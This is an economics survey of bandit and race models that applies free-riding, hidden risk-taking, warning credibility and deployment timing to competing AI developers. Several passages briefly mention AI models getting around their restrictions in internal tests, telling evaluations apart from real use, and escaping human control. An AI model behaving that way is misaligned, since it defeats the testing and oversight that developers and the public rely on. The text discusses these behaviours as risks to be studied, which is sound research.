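All these results are for Markov perfect equilibria, in which players cannot punish a rival for having held back. Hörner, Klein and Rady (2021) argue in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* that this restriction, rather than the nature of the problem, makes free-riding so hard to avoid.

Players can react to each other's past behaviour at short, regular intervals. They agree to experiment as a cooperating group would, and if one holds back, all the others stop. If the player who held back would then also want to stop, its decision ends all experimentation. It therefore has to weigh everything the group would learn against the loss from its own trial, as a cooperating group does.

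Whether the threat works depends on the kind of news. When payoffs fluctuate continuously, as in Bolton and Harris's model, the threat eliminates free-riding. When news comes as occasional successes, it may fail, because a success after a player has held back can make the technology attractive enough that this player is willing to continue alone. In one of Hörner and colleagues' five-player examples, a cooperating group stops experimenting when the probability that the technology is good falls to 27%. A player alone stops at 45.5%, and rivals who react only to beliefs stop at 45.0%. With threats, rivals can continue until 39.9%, which recovers only part of the experimentation lost to free-riding. If a single success proves the technology good, as in the drug game, threats do not extend the experiment beyond the point where a player alone would stop.

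These theorems do not cover breakdowns. Hörner and colleagues exclude bad news that arrives in jumps, and they state that their framework does not include Keller and Rady's model. In their closing comments, they only conjecture that threats would remove free-riding there as well. Hörner and Skrzypacz's earlier survey lists bad news among the cases where fully efficient equilibria exist, but the later paper is the better guide to what has been proved.

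The example shows why the conjecture is plausible, though. Suppose the belief is 80% and both players have agreed to use the technology, so each expects a lifetime cost of 9.6. A player who holds back saves 0.6 a year while it does so, but the other then stops. A short time later, the belief is either 100%, after a breakdown, or slightly below 80%. Both are above 75%, so the player who held back does not want to continue alone. It then bears the safe cost forever, which is 10, and the small saving from holding back briefly does not make up for the increase from 9.6.

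Hörner and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Hoelzemann and Klein, based on the game with successes. The subjects tended to take turns, much as in the equilibria without threats, rather than play the efficient equilibrium. It remains unclear why.

The model includes neither a race nor harm to others, and both would further weaken the threat among AI developers. A general halt punishes only a player who wants its rival to continue. A developer that holds back because it fears being harmed by a rival's disaster might be glad if the rival stopped too. A rival that expected to win the market by continuing would have little reason to carry out the threat.

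## Players who cannot see how much risk a rival has taken

In Keller and Rady's game, every player can see how much the others are using the risky technology. An AI developer would hear about a disaster at a rival, but it usually can't see how widely the rival uses its newest models internally, or how long it has done so. Bonatti and Hörner's version changes only this assumption, so that players can't see who else is using the technology. All players still learn of a breakdown as soon as it happens, and a single breakdown still proves the technology dangerous. Bonatti and Hörner compare this to tax evasion, where the decision to cheat is private but getting caught is usually public.

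### What silence means

A year without a catastrophe is evidence that the technology is safe if a player can see that its rival was using it. A player who can't see this can't rule out that the year was quiet because the rival hadn't started. Five years of its own use give a player five years of evidence, whatever the rival did. A player who has waited can interpret those years only by guessing whether the rival was using the technology.

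To calculate its posterior, a player replaces exp(−λKt) in the clean-record formula with two factors. One is exp(−λ × its own years of use). The other is exp(−λ × the rival's years of use), averaged over the player's guesses about when the rival started.

Suppose the prior probability of danger is 70% and λ is 0.2 a year. Player A starts at once and player B starts after four years. Each thinks its rival is equally likely to have started at once or not at all. Five years pass without a breakdown.

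If the technology is dangerous, A had a 37% chance of getting through its own five years without a breakdown. The chance that its rival caused no breakdown is 37% if the rival started at once and 100% if it never started, or 68% on average. Multiplying the two gives 25%, so A's posterior probability that the technology is dangerous is 0.7 × 0.25 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25), or 37%. B has only one year of its own, and its chance of getting through that year was 82%, so its posterior is 57%.

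| What the player assumes about its rival | A's probability of danger | B's probability of danger |
|---|---|---|
| It started at once | 24% | 41% |
| Even chance of either | 37% | 57% |
| It never started | 46% | 66% |

Both players started out equally optimistic, and neither has made a mistake. If they told each other their starting dates, they would learn that they had a combined six years of use, and both would move to 41%, leaving A more worried and B less worried than before.

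B also becomes more mistaken about A. A started at once and has been running the risk ever since, but B initially put the chance of this at 50%. After five years without a breakdown, B lowers it to 37%, because a breakdown is less likely if A has been idle.

A breakdown would end the disagreement by moving both beliefs to 100%. Without one, the odds B assigns to danger stay about 2.2 times A's as long as both use the technology and neither learns when the other started, although both beliefs gradually approach zero.

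### Why the players randomise

The starting dates so far have been arbitrary. We can work out which dates rivals would choose by using the costs and discount rate from the earlier two-player example and keeping the prior at 70%.

If B knew that A would start today, B would do best to wait 1.7 years. By then A's clean record would have lowered B's belief to 62.5%, the level at which it is worthwhile to join a rival who is already taking the risk. But if A knew that B would start in 1.7 years, A would rather wait 3.4 years, which would give B a reason to wait even longer. Once a player expects its rival to wait more than about 8.2 years, it prefers to start at once, and the cycle repeats. So for any pair of fixed start dates, at least one player would want to change its date.

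Players can solve this problem by using the technology at partial strength only if they can see each other. If a player who cannot be seen plans partial use but takes slightly more risk than planned, and nothing goes wrong, it becomes more optimistic than it expected to be and strictly prefers full use. Each player therefore either stays safe or uses the technology fully. The only equilibrium is for each to choose its starting date at random, a result Bonatti and Hörner prove for two players.

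By their formula, each player in the example starts at once with probability 14%, on a random date in the next 6.9 years with probability 43%, and at the end of that period with probability 43%. A player that waits until the end starts then because its belief has fallen to 62.5%. By that time, the belief of a player that started on the first day has fallen to 29%, even though both began with the same prior and have seen the same public record.

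Bonatti and Hörner point out that adoption dates vary a lot in practice. US states took up hybrid corn, tractors, computers and beta-blockers at different speeds, and one study they cite suggests that barriers to information are one reason. That fits the model, but states differ in many other ways that could explain the variation.

### What the players lose

At a prior of 70%, each player expects a lifetime cost of 9.00 when actions are hidden, compared with 8.50 when rivals can see each other's actions, 9.33 for a player alone and 8.40 for a cooperating player. Hiding the players' actions therefore reduces their share of the gains from cooperation from about 90% to 36%.

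Rivals who cannot see each other's risk-taking also learn much more slowly. After five years without a breakdown, rivals who could see each other would put the danger at a little under 30%. An outsider who knew only that the rivals could not see each other and that no breakdown had happened would still put it at 61%.

One reason is that the encouragement effect disappears. A trial can't encourage a rival that doesn't see it, so nobody starts above 75%, the cutoff for a player acting alone. Adding players doesn't help either, because each one waits longer when there are more others to learn from, and the expected cost stays at 9.00.

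With good news, visibility has the opposite effect. Players who see a rival's trial produce no success lose hope and cut back, so players do better when they can't see each other's trials. The argument for making risk-taking visible therefore applies to AI catastrophe only because catastrophe is bad news.

Bonatti and Hörner also consider remedies that don't require players to reveal their actions. They show that it helps if a mediator privately advises each player when to start, so that the dates fall closer together, but they can't work out the best scheme. Players could also agree to compensate whoever suffers a breakdown. In a 2015 working paper, Bonatti and Hörner find that a well-designed compensation scheme restores the cooperative outcome even when actions are hidden. AI developers could perhaps insure each other against a costly security failure in this way, but no such scheme could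 pay out after a terminal catastrophe.

When players can see each other's actions, they take more risk, which makes them better off because free-riding had left them taking too little. In a race that already pushes developers to take too much risk, the same increase could be harmful. Bonatti and Hörner's model includes neither a race nor harm to others, so it can't show whether the benefit or the harm would be larger.

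### When failures are hidden too

AI developers can also keep some failures to themselves, such as a model that gets around its restrictions during an internal test. If a developer reports no failures, its rivals can't rule out that it had some and didn't disclose them.

Suppose a player's belief is at 70%, and it knows that its rival has used the technology fully for five years but has heard of no breakdown. If every breakdown became public, the player's belief would fall to 46%. If only half did, and the rival carried on after the hidden ones, the belief would fall to 59%. If the rival could hide all of them, the belief would stay at 70%.

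A player may still learn something from a rival's conduct. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, study players who see each other's actions but not the results. In their model, the risky option produces successes if it is good, and a player who has had a success keeps using it. A player who keeps using it without a success may therefore lead its rival to suspect there has been one. The rival then experiments more, and the first player can learn from that. The players experiment at least as much as they would if results were public, and in equilibria without randomising they experiment at least as much as would be best for the group.

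Renault and his colleagues don't study breakdowns, but similar reasoning suggests that a player who cares only about its own losses would stop after a conclusive failure. Such a rival's continued use is therefore reassuring. A developer in a race might carry on to protect its lead even after a failure, and its continued use would then be much weaker evidence of safety.

### Which news to publish first

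A regulator that could see the results would have to decide what to publish and when. Knoepfle and Salmi (2024), in *Dynamic Evidence Disclosure*, find that it should publish bad news at once and delay good news.

In the model, many people each decide when, if ever, to make an irreversible investment in a new technology. Their investments generate evidence, and a single piece of it settles whether the technology is good or bad. Everyone would invest immediately if they expected no news, but many prefer to wait and learn from the others, so evidence accumulates slowly. The regulator, which can delay evidence but can't invent it, commits in advance to a publication policy.

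Bad news is worth more than good news to someone who is waiting to invest. Suppose the investment is worth 10 if the technology is good and −10 if it is bad, and a person with a discount rate of 10% plans to invest in a year. Good news today lets this person invest a year early, which is worth about 1. Bad news avoids a loss of 10, even if it arrives the day before the investment. Delaying good news therefore does little harm and gives people less reason to wait. They invest sooner, so any bad evidence appears sooner and protects those who have not yet invested.

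Knoepfle and Salmi show that nobody is worse off under this policy than under full transparency, and that people who are more patient gain. They compare it with clinical trials, which must report severe side effects immediately but publish evidence of benefit at the end.

Their advice about bad news applies more easily to AI than their advice about good news. Delaying good news is meant to speed up adoption, which is too slow in their model because of free-riding. The model also assumes that the technology harms only its adopters. If competition already makes AI developers deploy too fast, a regulator would want to slow them down. In this model, promising to publish safety findings promptly would help by giving developers a reason to wait.

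### Warnings that rivals doubt

Without such a regulator, developers must decide for themselves whether to warn each other. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, examines why leaving this decision to them might fail. In its model, two competing labs each have a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

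A lab that persuades its rival to slow down gains ground in the race, so the rival has reason to suspect exaggeration. The paper finds that a lab can damage trust by selectively disclosing information to make a danger look worse. It also finds that labs may set too high a risk threshold for action because they fear losing their position. Even compelling warnings then fail to bring about joint action, an outcome the paper calls a hysteresis trap.

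A simple calculation, not from the paper, shows how quickly suspicion weakens a warning. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a lab has alarming evidence, and it always issues a warning when it does. If it never warns otherwise, a warning is conclusive. If it also warns half the time when it has no such evidence, a warning raises the probability that the evidence exists only from 20% to 33%. If the rival could check the evidence and expose nine in ten of these false alarms, a warning that survived the check would raise the probability to 83%. The paper similarly concludes that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence for itself.

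This suspicion has surfaced in public at least once. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Ding (2026) recounts in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* that Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

### Warnings that rivals believe

Ding shows that a warning can be dangerous even when the rival fully believes it, because the rival can also infer from it how far ahead the sender is. In Ding's model, a lab has proof of a dangerous capability and decides whether to publish it. Publishing helps outsiders defend themselves, for example by patching software. But advanced labs are more likely to find such dangers, so the rival may conclude that it is falling behind and speed up, even though the proof makes speeding up look riskier.

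In Ding's numerical example, 70% of labs with such proof are advanced. The rival speeds up if it thinks the chance that it faces an advanced lab is above 60%. Advanced labs have more to lose if the rival speeds up, so only 18% of them publish their proof, compared with 28% of the others. As a result, 60% of the labs that publish are advanced. This makes the rival indifferent between speeding up and not, and it speeds up 61% of the time when a lab publishes.

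A warning reduces the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points through better defences, but if the rival responds by speeding up, that adds 4 points. The rival speeds up only some of the time, so a warning still reduces the chance by about 0.6 points on average. If the government pays labs considerably more to report, more of them do, but the rival then speeds up after every warning, and each warning raises the chance of an accident by 1 point.

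A confidential channel to defenders works better. When Ding adds one to the example before the payment rises, the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings. Even a small chance of this leads some advanced labs to report confidentially, which doesn't alert the rival. The share of advanced labs that report, publicly or confidentially, rises from 18% to 31%.

Voluntary warnings are also safe on balance if the lab warns only to prevent an accident that would harm it too, because it would stay silent if it expected the rival's reaction to outweigh the better defences. Warnings are no longer guaranteed to be safe if the lab also gains publicity or a subsidy from warning, or if its rival's haste mainly endangers other people.

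Ding's game has a race and a shared accident, but the players act only once and learn nothing from a disaster-free record. Some evidence suggests that labs react to news of each other's progress. According to Ding, OpenAI reported starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. But that was news of a success, and Ding acknowledges that public records can't show whether the Mythos warning changed OpenAI's release schedule.

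### What AI rivals could see in late 2026

AI developers learn about each other's released models by using them, but they know much less about what happens before release. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this as a race in which rivals observe a firm's internal capabilities only after a delay.

Outside evaluators can only partly close the gap. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR examine non-public evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Ding describes this danger, and the redactions may well have been justified. But rivals can't verify the redacted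 evidence and have to trust METR's reading of it, even though METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

In a separate review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July 2026 models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. A competitor would find it hard to judge from public information whether they had.

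Governments have concentrated on sharing news of incidents. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, but *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and others signed the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which promises shared alerts about serious incidents but sets no deadlines. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. The French group CeSIA said the Call lacks enforcement power, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

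Even if both arrangements worked perfectly, they would only make breakdowns public. Breakdowns are already public in Bonatti and Hörner's model, and the players still delay, disagree and learn slowly because they don't know how much risk the others have taken. To interpret a year without alerts, a developer would also need to know roughly how many powerful models its rivals had been running, for how long and with what access. Medical regulators collect this kind of information. Bonatti and Hörner cite the US Food and Drug Administration's system for identifying medical devices, which provides data on how widely each device is used and how patients fare.

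## Two AI firms choosing when to deploy

A developer that lets its rival deploy first can learn from the rival's experience, but it may find the market taken when it is ready to enter. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models both effects with two AI firms, each of which can also test its own system while it waits.

In this two-period model, the firms race under an unknown danger and can learn about it, but both start from the same prior. An unsafe system always causes what Choi and colleagues call a catastrophic event in its first period of use. The firm survives, pays for part of the harm and withdraws the system, so the event is a breakdown rather than a terminal catastrophe.

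### One firm with a safety test

Let λ be the probability that a firm's system is unsafe. (In the bandit models, λ stood for a hazard rate.) A safe system earns the firm a profit of 1 in each period of use. An unsafe system costs the firm L, its liability for the harm. The second period counts δ times as much as the first.

A firm that deploys at once has an expected payoff of (1 − λ)(1 + δ) − λL. It can instead spend the first period testing. The test never raises a false alarm and detects an unsafe system with probability β. If the test finds nothing, the firm deploys in the second period, so the expected payoff from waiting is δ[(1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)L].

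Suppose L = 4 and δ = 1. Deploying at once is then worth 2 − 6λ, which is positive if λ is below 33%. With a weak test that detects a quarter of unsafe systems (β = 0.25), waiting is worth 1 − 4λ. This is less than the value of deploying at once when λ is below 33%, and negative when λ is above 33%. The firm therefore ignores the test, deploying at once if λ is below 33% and never deploying if it is above.

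With a strong test (β = 0.75), waiting is worth 1 − 2λ. The firm deploys at once if λ is below 25%, tests first if it is between 25% and 50%, and gives up if it is above 50%. The test delays some systems that the firm would otherwise have released immediately, but lets the firm release others that it would never have released without the test. When the two periods count equally, a test must detect at least half of unsafe systems to affect the firm's decision.

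The firm ignores harm beyond its liability, L, and benefits to consumers beyond its own profit. If D is the total harm and C the benefit to consumers, the two omissions cancel out when L = D/(1 + C). For example, if consumers gain 2 for every 1 of profit, a liability of 4 is right for a harm of 12. If the harm were 30 and the liability stayed at 4, a firm with the strong test would still deploy at once at any risk below 25%, while society would want that only below 12%.

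### A rival with a similar system

When there are two firms, the similarity of their systems matters. Choi and colleagues measure it with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the risks are independent and 1 if the systems are either both safe or both unsafe. If each system is unsafe with probability λ, both are unsafe with probability λ² + ρλ(1 − λ). Choi and colleagues expect ρ to be high because developers build most AI products on a few similar general-purpose models.

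A firm that waits while its rival deploys learns from its own private test and from the rival's result, which is public. Suppose that each firm's system has a 30% chance of being dangerous (λ = 0.3), that a test detects a dangerous system half the time (β = 0.5), and that the two systems' risks are strongly correlated (ρ = 0.8). If the waiting firm's test finds nothing, its estimate of its own risk falls from 30% to about 18%. If the rival's system then proves safe, the estimate falls to about 3%.

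If the rival's system proves unsafe, the estimate rises to 75%, only a little below the 86% it would reach without the clean test. With L = 4, one period of deployment breaks even at a risk of 20%, so the firm would deploy if the rival succeeded but not if it failed. It would deploy despite the rival's failure only if its test detected at least 96% of unsafe systems.

But a firm that waits can lose market share to its rival. Firms that deploy at the same time split the market equally. If one deploys first and its system is safe, it keeps a share k of the market when the other arrives, where k is more than half, so the first-mover advantage is k − ½. Choi and colleagues give several reasons for this advantage: early users supply data that improve the system, customers find it hard to switch, and a firm with better AI can use it to speed up its own research.

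### Why both firms may rush

If tests are perfect, deploying early reveals nothing that a test would not. In that case, the two firms together do best by waiting if early deployment loses money on average.

In this example, λ = 0.55, L = 1, δ = 1 and ρ = 0.8, and one period's profit from the whole market is set to 100. A firm that deploys alone in the first period loses 10 on average in that period. The table shows each firm's expected payoff over both periods.

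| First mover's share | Both wait | Both deploy early | Deploy early alone | Wait while the rival deploys | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25 | 20 | 27 | 13 | Both deploy early |
| 70% | 25 | 20 | 23 | 17 | Both deploy early, or both wait |
| 60% | 25 | 20 | 19 | 21 | Both wait |

When the first mover keeps 80% of the market, each firm does better by deploying early, whatever the other does. Both therefore deploy early and earn 20 each, although each would have earned 25 if both had waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

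When the first mover keeps 70%, a firm wants to wait if its rival waits and to deploy if its rival deploys. Both waiting and both deploying are therefore equilibria, and fear of missing out can lead the firms to the worse one, in which both deploy.

A rival's deployment has this effect because it halves the expected loss a firm takes on by deploying. Deploying early raises a firm's later market share by 20 percentage points either way, from 50% to 70% if it goes alone and from 30% to 50% if it joins a rival. But a firm that goes alone bears the whole expected loss of 10 in the first period, while two firms that go together bear 5 each.

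This assumes that a firm with half the customers has half the liability. That is reasonable for bad medical advice, but less so for a system that could escape its developer's control, which might be just as dangerous with half as many users. If each firm faced the full liability regardless of its market share, then in the first row each would lose about 8 by deploying together instead of earning 20, so only one firm would deploy early.

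Some experimental evidence suggests that people react to rivals in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices partly on their opponent's previous actions, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. But unsafe development offered a way to catch up, so the experiment does not test whether shared losses matter.

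### Correlation pulls in both directions

Similar systems make a race more likely because the firms split the market, and so benefit from a larger share, only if both systems turn out to be safe. At λ = 0.55, the chance that both are safe is 20% if the risks are independent and 40% if ρ = 0.8. If the first mover gets 80% of the market, that higher chance raises the average gain from going first from 6 to 12. Since the first-period loss is 10, a firm would go first alone only if ρ = 0.8.

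When the two firms' systems are similar, each firm also learns more from its rival's experience, which is a reason to wait. This reason applies only if the rival's failure would stop the firm from deploying. In that case, a higher correlation between the systems makes the firm more willing to wait while the rival deploys. A firm whose own test is so accurate that it would deploy anyway gains nothing by watching, so correlation only strengthens the incentive to race.

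A firm that expects its rival to wait has nobody to watch. For that firm, a higher correlation always makes going first more attractive.

### Free-riding against the first-mover advantage

The next example shows how the two forces combine when the firms' systems are perfectly correlated, so that one firm's trial reveals whether both systems are dangerous. The probability of danger is 60%, and L and δ are again 1.

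| Test detects | First mover's share | Both wait | Both deploy early | Deploy early alone | Wait while the rival deploys | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 60% | 7 | 10 | 4 | 16 | Both wait |
| 75% | 90% | 7 | 10 | 16 | 4 | Both deploy early |
| 90% | 60% | 14 | 10 | 4 | 16 | Both wait |
| 90% | 90% | 14 | 10 | 16 | 4 | Both deploy early |

In the first row, the firms would do better to deploy early, because their tests miss too much. But each would rather watch the other take the risk, so neither deploys, and they earn 7 instead of 10. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry. The same free-riding occurs in Keller and Rady's game, but here going first also has a commercial reward.

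If that reward is large enough, as in the second row, it overcomes the free-riding and both firms deploy, which is the best outcome for them. With a better test, the same reward leaves the firms worse off. In the last row they would earn 14 by waiting, but the temptation to make 16 by deploying first alone leaves them with 10.

Improving the test's accuracy from 75% to 90% therefore creates a race to the bottom here. The firms still don't wait, even though waiting is now the better choice. With a perfect test, waiting would be worth 20, and each firm would be willing to wait if it trusted the other to wait too. Choi and colleagues find that both problems usually arise at intermediate levels of accuracy.

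### The three regimes

For L = δ = 1, Choi and colleagues work out which problem can arise at each level of risk.

| Probability that a system is unsafe | First mover's share | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | Any | None: both deploy early, which suits them jointly |
| 50% to 67% | Above λ/(2 − 2λ) | Race to the bottom |
| 50% to 67% | Below λ/(2 − 2λ) | Insufficient entry |
| 67% to 73% | Any | Insufficient entry |
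| Above 73% | Any | None: both wait, which suits them jointly |

The dividing line λ/(2 − 2λ) is a market share of 61% when the risk is 55%, 75% when it is 60%, and 93% when it is 65%. As the risk grows, a larger first-mover advantage is needed to start a race. Whether a problem occurs also depends on the accuracy of the tests and the correlation between the systems. The analysis leaves out tests too poor for firms to simply act on the results.

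The table also assumes that when there are two equilibria, the firms reach the better one. Without that assumption, races are possible in many more cases. Fear of missing out can then cause a race even when the two systems' risks are independent, and in part of the insufficient-entry regime.

A firm may free-ride even when its risk is independent of its rival's. If going first brings little advantage, it may wait in the hope that the rival will fail and leave it the whole market, even though the failure would teach it nothing about its own system.

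The risks above 50%, which may seem too extreme to matter for AI, arise because a liability equal to one period's profit makes firms willing to take large risks. With a liability of L = 4, perfect correlation, a 90% test and a 90% share for the first mover, the race to the bottom occurs at risks between about 24% and 28%, and fear of missing out can extend it to 31%.

### What is best for society

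If the potential harm is large enough and the two periods count about equally, society is better off when neither firm deploys early. In the example with perfectly correlated systems, early deployment has a 60% chance of causing harm. If both firms wait and test, the chance falls to 26% with the 75% test and 11% with the 90% test.

Therefore, when the harm is large, a race that hurts the firms also hurts everyone else. Insufficient entry does not necessarily hurt the public, because Choi and colleagues define it by comparison with the firms' joint profits. In the first row of that example, the firms lose money by waiting for each other. But if consumers gain 2 for every 1 of profit, society is better off if the firms wait once the total harm exceeds about 3.6 times one period's profit from the whole market. Free-riding would therefore protect the public if the catastrophe were serious.

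The conclusion reverses if the second period matters much more than the first and tests are poor, because waiting then mostly postpones the harm to the more important period. If the systems are perfectly correlated and a test detects half of the unsafe ones, society prefers early deployment once the second period counts more than 1.33 times as much as the first, however large the harm. The reversal holds only if society survives the first failure.

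Choi and colleagues also find that society is never better off when only one firm deploys early than when both do. In their model, two firms that split the market cause no more total harm than one firm serving all of it, and two trials reveal at least as much as one. If each unsafe system could cause the whole catastrophe by itself, letting one firm go first while the other watched could be safer. If the two systems were perfectly correlated, one trial would also reveal as much as two.

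### How large are these forces in practice?

The evidence on the first-mover advantage is mixed. ChatGPT has kept its early lead, but 82% of the 237 users surveyed in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) had used at least two AI models in the previous six months. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that developers using OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, adopted better models within weeks, even from companies that had not been known for leading models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's traffic in mid-2025, but that closed models from the four leading US laboratories handled only 23% by July 2026.

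However, OpenRouter's customers are unusually ready to switch. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) notes that these data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts, and that businesses switch more slowly once they have built a model into their systems. The advantage may therefore be small among independent software developers and much larger among large companies.

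Developers race because they expect to gain an advantage. A laboratory may believe that its AI will speed up its research so much that rivals never catch up. But it can get that benefit by using the model internally, without releasing it, so this belief explains a race to build AI better than a race to deploy it.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, rather than the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

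*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that such figures depend on what one counts as independent. For example, two unrelated models may succeed and fail on the same questions because some questions are harder than others. Shared mistakes in an exam are also only indirect evidence about shared dangers, so they make a high ρ plausible but don't establish its value.

Testing seems to be getting harder. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that pre-deployment tests do not reliably predict real-world risk, and that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use. If β is low, firms in the model have less reason to delay deployment for testing and more reason to let a rival take the risk.

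### The proposed remedies

Choi and colleagues first recommend setting liability at the level that makes the firms' joint interests match society's. That works for moderate harms. But if a catastrophe cost 1,200 times a firm's profit per period and consumers gained $2 for every $1 of profit, that level would be 400 periods' profit, which few firms could pay. A firm that would go bankrupt long before paying that much would behave as if its liability were much smaller.

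Even if liability were set correctly, each firm would still have a reason to get ahead of the other. To reduce the first-mover advantage, Choi and colleagues suggest public support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models would give customers a cheap alternative to the leader's product. But Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall such models after release, and that their safeguards are easier to remove. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes the spread of risk as irreversible once the weights are public. Supporting open-weight models would therefore weaken the race partly by giving up the ability to withdraw an unsafe system.

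Choi and colleagues also want AI systems to be less alike, and propose giving academic researchers more computing power and data so that they can try other approaches. In the model, diversity makes a race less likely but raises the chance that at least one system is unsafe. At λ = 0.3, that chance is 34% for two systems with a correlation of 0.8 and 51% for two independent ones. Expected harm is the same in both cases in the model, because a single unsafe system does only part of the damage. If one unsafe system is enough to cause a catastrophe, diversity could make matters worse.

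When the firms race only from fear of missing out, they can avoid the race without payments or penalties, as long as each is confident that the other will wait. Talking to each other might be enough to create that confidence, but Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust action may deter US laboratories from cooperating on safety even when cooperation is clearly beneficial.

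Choi and colleagues think direct regulation, such as the risk-based rules in the EU's AI Act, may be justified because governments may be unable to change market shares or technical similarity much. They acknowledge that international competition makes such regulation difficult. The European Commission has proposed delaying parts of the Act until 2027, and the US administration wants less regulation. Choi and colleagues therefore suggest that the United States and China cooperate, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear weapons.

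In another model, from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that when there are too many firms, the firms race to build human-level AI even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. In some of their cases, mergers or a cautious public developer can improve welfare. The model points towards having fewer competitors, which fits poorly with a policy of helping more of them catch up.

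### Withdrawal, quick answers and a rival's failure

As in Gans's analysis, early deployment is less attractive if a firm cannot withdraw an unsafe system. In the one-firm example, suppose a firm that deploys an unsafe system early must pay the liability of 4 in both periods. With the strong test available, it should then deploy at once only if the risk is below 12.5%, rather than 25%. The weak test now becomes useful, and the firm should run it before deciding whether to deploy if the risk is between 17% and 25%.

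A company can realistically withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but this is much less realistic once the company has published the weights or the model has helped someone build a weapon.

The model also assumes that one period of use settles whether a system is safe. Bengio and colleagues say that evidence about AI risks is slow to emerge. Suppose instead that an unsafe system has only a one-in-five chance of causing harm in its first period. In the earlier example, where the firm's own clean test left it with a risk of 18%, a period without harm from its rival's system would lower the estimate only to 15%, instead of 3%. Watching the rival would then be worth much less, while the market share gained by moving first would be worth the same. Firms may therefore be more inclined to race than to free-ride when dangers are slow to appear.

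Finally, in the model, a rival's failure does no direct harm to the firm that waited. If that firm's own system is safe, it even gains the whole market. In reality, one company's disaster could turn the public and regulators against every AI company. An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expected developers to want to avoid an "AI Three Mile Island" for this reason, referring to the 1979 American nuclear accident.

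Such a backlash would make waiting more valuable for both firms. But it would give a firm little reason to wait if the firm expected its rival to deploy anyway, because the rival's failure would hurt the firm whether or not it had deployed too. The problem is worse if a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes.

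## When a catastrophe harms every player

In the models discussed so far, a firm that lets its rival deploy first is safe if the rival's system fails. But waiting would not protect the firm from a pandemic started with an AI's help or from a system that escaped human control.

### What waiting is worth

The numbers in the table below are invented for illustration. Two firms have such similar systems that the first deployment shows whether both are dangerous, and the probability of danger is 50%. Each firm earns 10 if it keeps its old technology. If the new technology is safe, the firm that deploys it first earns 24 and the firm that follows earns 18. If it is dangerous, the disaster costs 10. Firms that survive go back to the old technology and earn 10, but after a terminal catastrophe they earn nothing more.

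| Kind of harm | Go first | Let the rival go first | Gain from letting the rival go first | Neither deploys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private and survivable | 12 | 14 | +2 | 10 |
| Shared and survivable | 12 | 9 | −3 | 10 |
| Terminal catastrophe | 7 | 4 | −3 | 10 |

When the harm is private, a firm that waits either follows safely and earns 18 or keeps its old 10. When the harm is shared, the same firm ends up with 0 if the technology is dangerous, because the rival's disaster harms it too. It has also given up the first-mover advantage, so it would have done better to go first.

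A terminal catastrophe lowers both payoffs by the same amount, so the gain from waiting stays at −3. Increasing the harm from 10 to 100 would lower both payoffs by another 45 and leave that gain unchanged. But going first now yields only 7, while each firm would have 10 if neither deployed, so a firm that trusted its rival to hold back would hold back too.

When the harm is shared but survivable, deploying first has a payoff of 12, compared with 10 if neither firm deploys. The trial is worth the risk because the firms can return to the old technology after a failure.

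### A failure that nobody can learn from

The earlier breakdown example shows how much this option to stop is worth. In Keller and Rady's game, a player acting alone tries the technology whenever the probability of danger is below 75%.

Suppose the player cannot go back to the safe technology after a breakdown. A dangerous technology then costs 2 a year forever, a present cost of 20 at a discount rate of 10%. The safe technology has a present cost of 10, so the player should start only if 20p is below 10, where p is the probability that the technology is dangerous. Its cutoff belief falls from 75% to 50%, the same as for a player who cares only about this year's costs, because it can no longer act on what it learns from a breakdown.

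A terminal catastrophe can cost far more than that. If the first breakdown ends the game and costs X, a lone player's cutoff is

p = s(r + λ) / (rλX)

or 15/X in the example. A loss of 30 gives a cutoff of 50%, and a loss of 300 gives 5%.

Now suppose that a rival is already using the technology fully, and that its catastrophe would end the game for both. A player who stays safe can watch the rival's record and join later. If the two players' risks add up, the belief below which it should join is

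p = s(r + 2λ) / (rλX)

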